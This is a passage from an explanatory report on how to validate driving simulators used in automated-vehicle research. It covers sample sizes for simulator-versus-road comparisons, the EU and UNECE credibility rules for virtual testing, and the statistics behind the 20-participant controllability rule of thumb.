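If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, the interval extends about 0.28 seconds either side of the average, and the simulator passes if the average difference is no more than 0.22 seconds. The laboratory could instead test 24 people only on the road and compare them with the original 40. If times vary between people with a standard deviation of 1 second, the interval would extend about 0.43 seconds either side, and the simulator would pass only if the two averages were within 0.07 seconds of each other.

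Testing the new group in both settings also helps explain a missed prediction. If its members average 2.8 seconds both on the road and in the simulator, the prediction missed because they are quicker than the original 40, not because of the simulator.

A road test with only one condition can check only whether the simulator gives the right response time. To check a ranking or the size of an effect, the researchers need to test two mild conditions on the road and predict the difference between them. For example, they could give a routine request to take over driving to people holding a phone and to people with empty hands.

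A pass supports using the simulator for routine requests, but applying that result to the stationary lorry still requires an assumption. If the simulator is wrong by more than the margin even for the routine request, there is little reason to trust its times for the lorries. With only 24 people, the interval may include values both inside and outside the margin, in which case the test is inconclusive.

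### What regulators and industry codes accept

Regulators' detailed rules for virtual testing mostly concern how well software represents the vehicle and its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles and includes principles for judging whether a simulation is credible. Manufacturers must define the simulation's purpose, check the code, find out which inputs affect the results most, and compare the results with real measurements. They must also justify how much difference they accept between simulation and reality, and add safety margins where the uncertainty requires it. A laboratory with a driving simulator could usefully follow the same steps.

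The regulation defines "driver-in-the-loop" testing as testing how people and automation interact, usually in a driving simulator, and its principles apply to any simulation used to validate an automated driving system. However, the models it lists for validation represent the vehicle, its sensors and its environment, including the weather and interactions between road users. The principles do not specifically require a manufacturer to check that participants behave as they would on the road, so a simulator could pass all the listed checks even if the people in it brake too early or accept unrealistic gaps.

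The physical tests in the regulation don't fill this gap, because they use dummies. They test how the vehicle responds to a pedestrian target crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist target crossing at 15 km/h, so they can't show how people respond to the vehicle. Take-over requests hardly arise under these rules, since a vehicle that a person can also drive may switch between manual and automated driving only when standing still. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment of March 2026, added requirements for automated parking but left the credibility principles unchanged.

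The United Nations rules are newer and broader. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation for driverless systems. There are two versions because countries belong to different agreements. Under one agreement, each country decides how much of the text to put into its own law, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety agency. The other version, Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in its agreement object within six months of the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

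Manufacturers will have to show, using simulations, test tracks and real traffic, that their systems are at least as safe as a competent human driver. According to UN News (2026), virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, an article by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes a paragraph requiring assessors to consider the combined coverage of all three kinds of test. Combining the tests resembles checking a simulator result against another method, but the aim here is to cover enough driving situations.

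The rules drafted for automated driving systems seem unlikely to settle how many participants a study needs or how quickly drivers must respond. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on companies' safety management, their safety arguments and monitoring after launch than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, also describes an approach that doesn't depend on explicit performance measures.

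NHTSA's notice lists the safety of interactions with users separately from the test environment. It is less clear how a manufacturer should prove that a simulator study of those interactions is credible. One proposal from June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. An assessor could then check whether those limitations include how people behave in the simulator. Official guidance on interpreting the rules may help, but it is not expected to be adopted before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

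In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a clearer test of whether a user is "suitably engaged" before the automation hands over control. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the person would have to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. They could look at several areas relevant to driving. If they were not engaged in time, the car would have to stop safely by itself. Regulators would need evidence about behaviour to set limits for such a test, and most of the research on take-overs comes from simulators.

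Regulators also receive evidence about people's opinions. In October, Japan proposed technical requirements for a lamp to mark automated cars, citing surveys in four countries in which about 70 per cent of respondents wanted to be able to identify them. Those answers don't show how people would behave near such a car. In the Dutch field test, drivers were willing to pull out closer in front of a marked car.

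For driver assistance at Level 2, a separate United Nations regulation, No. 171, has its own annex on the credibility of virtual tests.

Industry codes cover human behaviour more directly through controllability tests, in which drivers face a system failure or limit and researchers check whether they can avoid harm. A long-standing rule of thumb in the car industry is to test 20 people and require all of them to succeed. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that all 20 succeed is *p*²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.86. A perfect result is therefore good evidence that at least 86 per cent of drivers would cope, but much weaker evidence that failures are rare. If one driver in ten would fail, all 20 participants would still succeed about 12 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that at least 99 per cent would cope, researchers would need to test about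 300 people without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that participants are a random sample of drivers and behave as they would on the road. If the test takes place in a simulator, the 86 per cent applies to driving in that simulator, and applying it to real roads requires absolute validity. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles* warns that manufacturers' older tests of in-car displays and controls do not transfer easily to automated driving, because companies designed them mainly to limit distraction in people who were driving the whole time.
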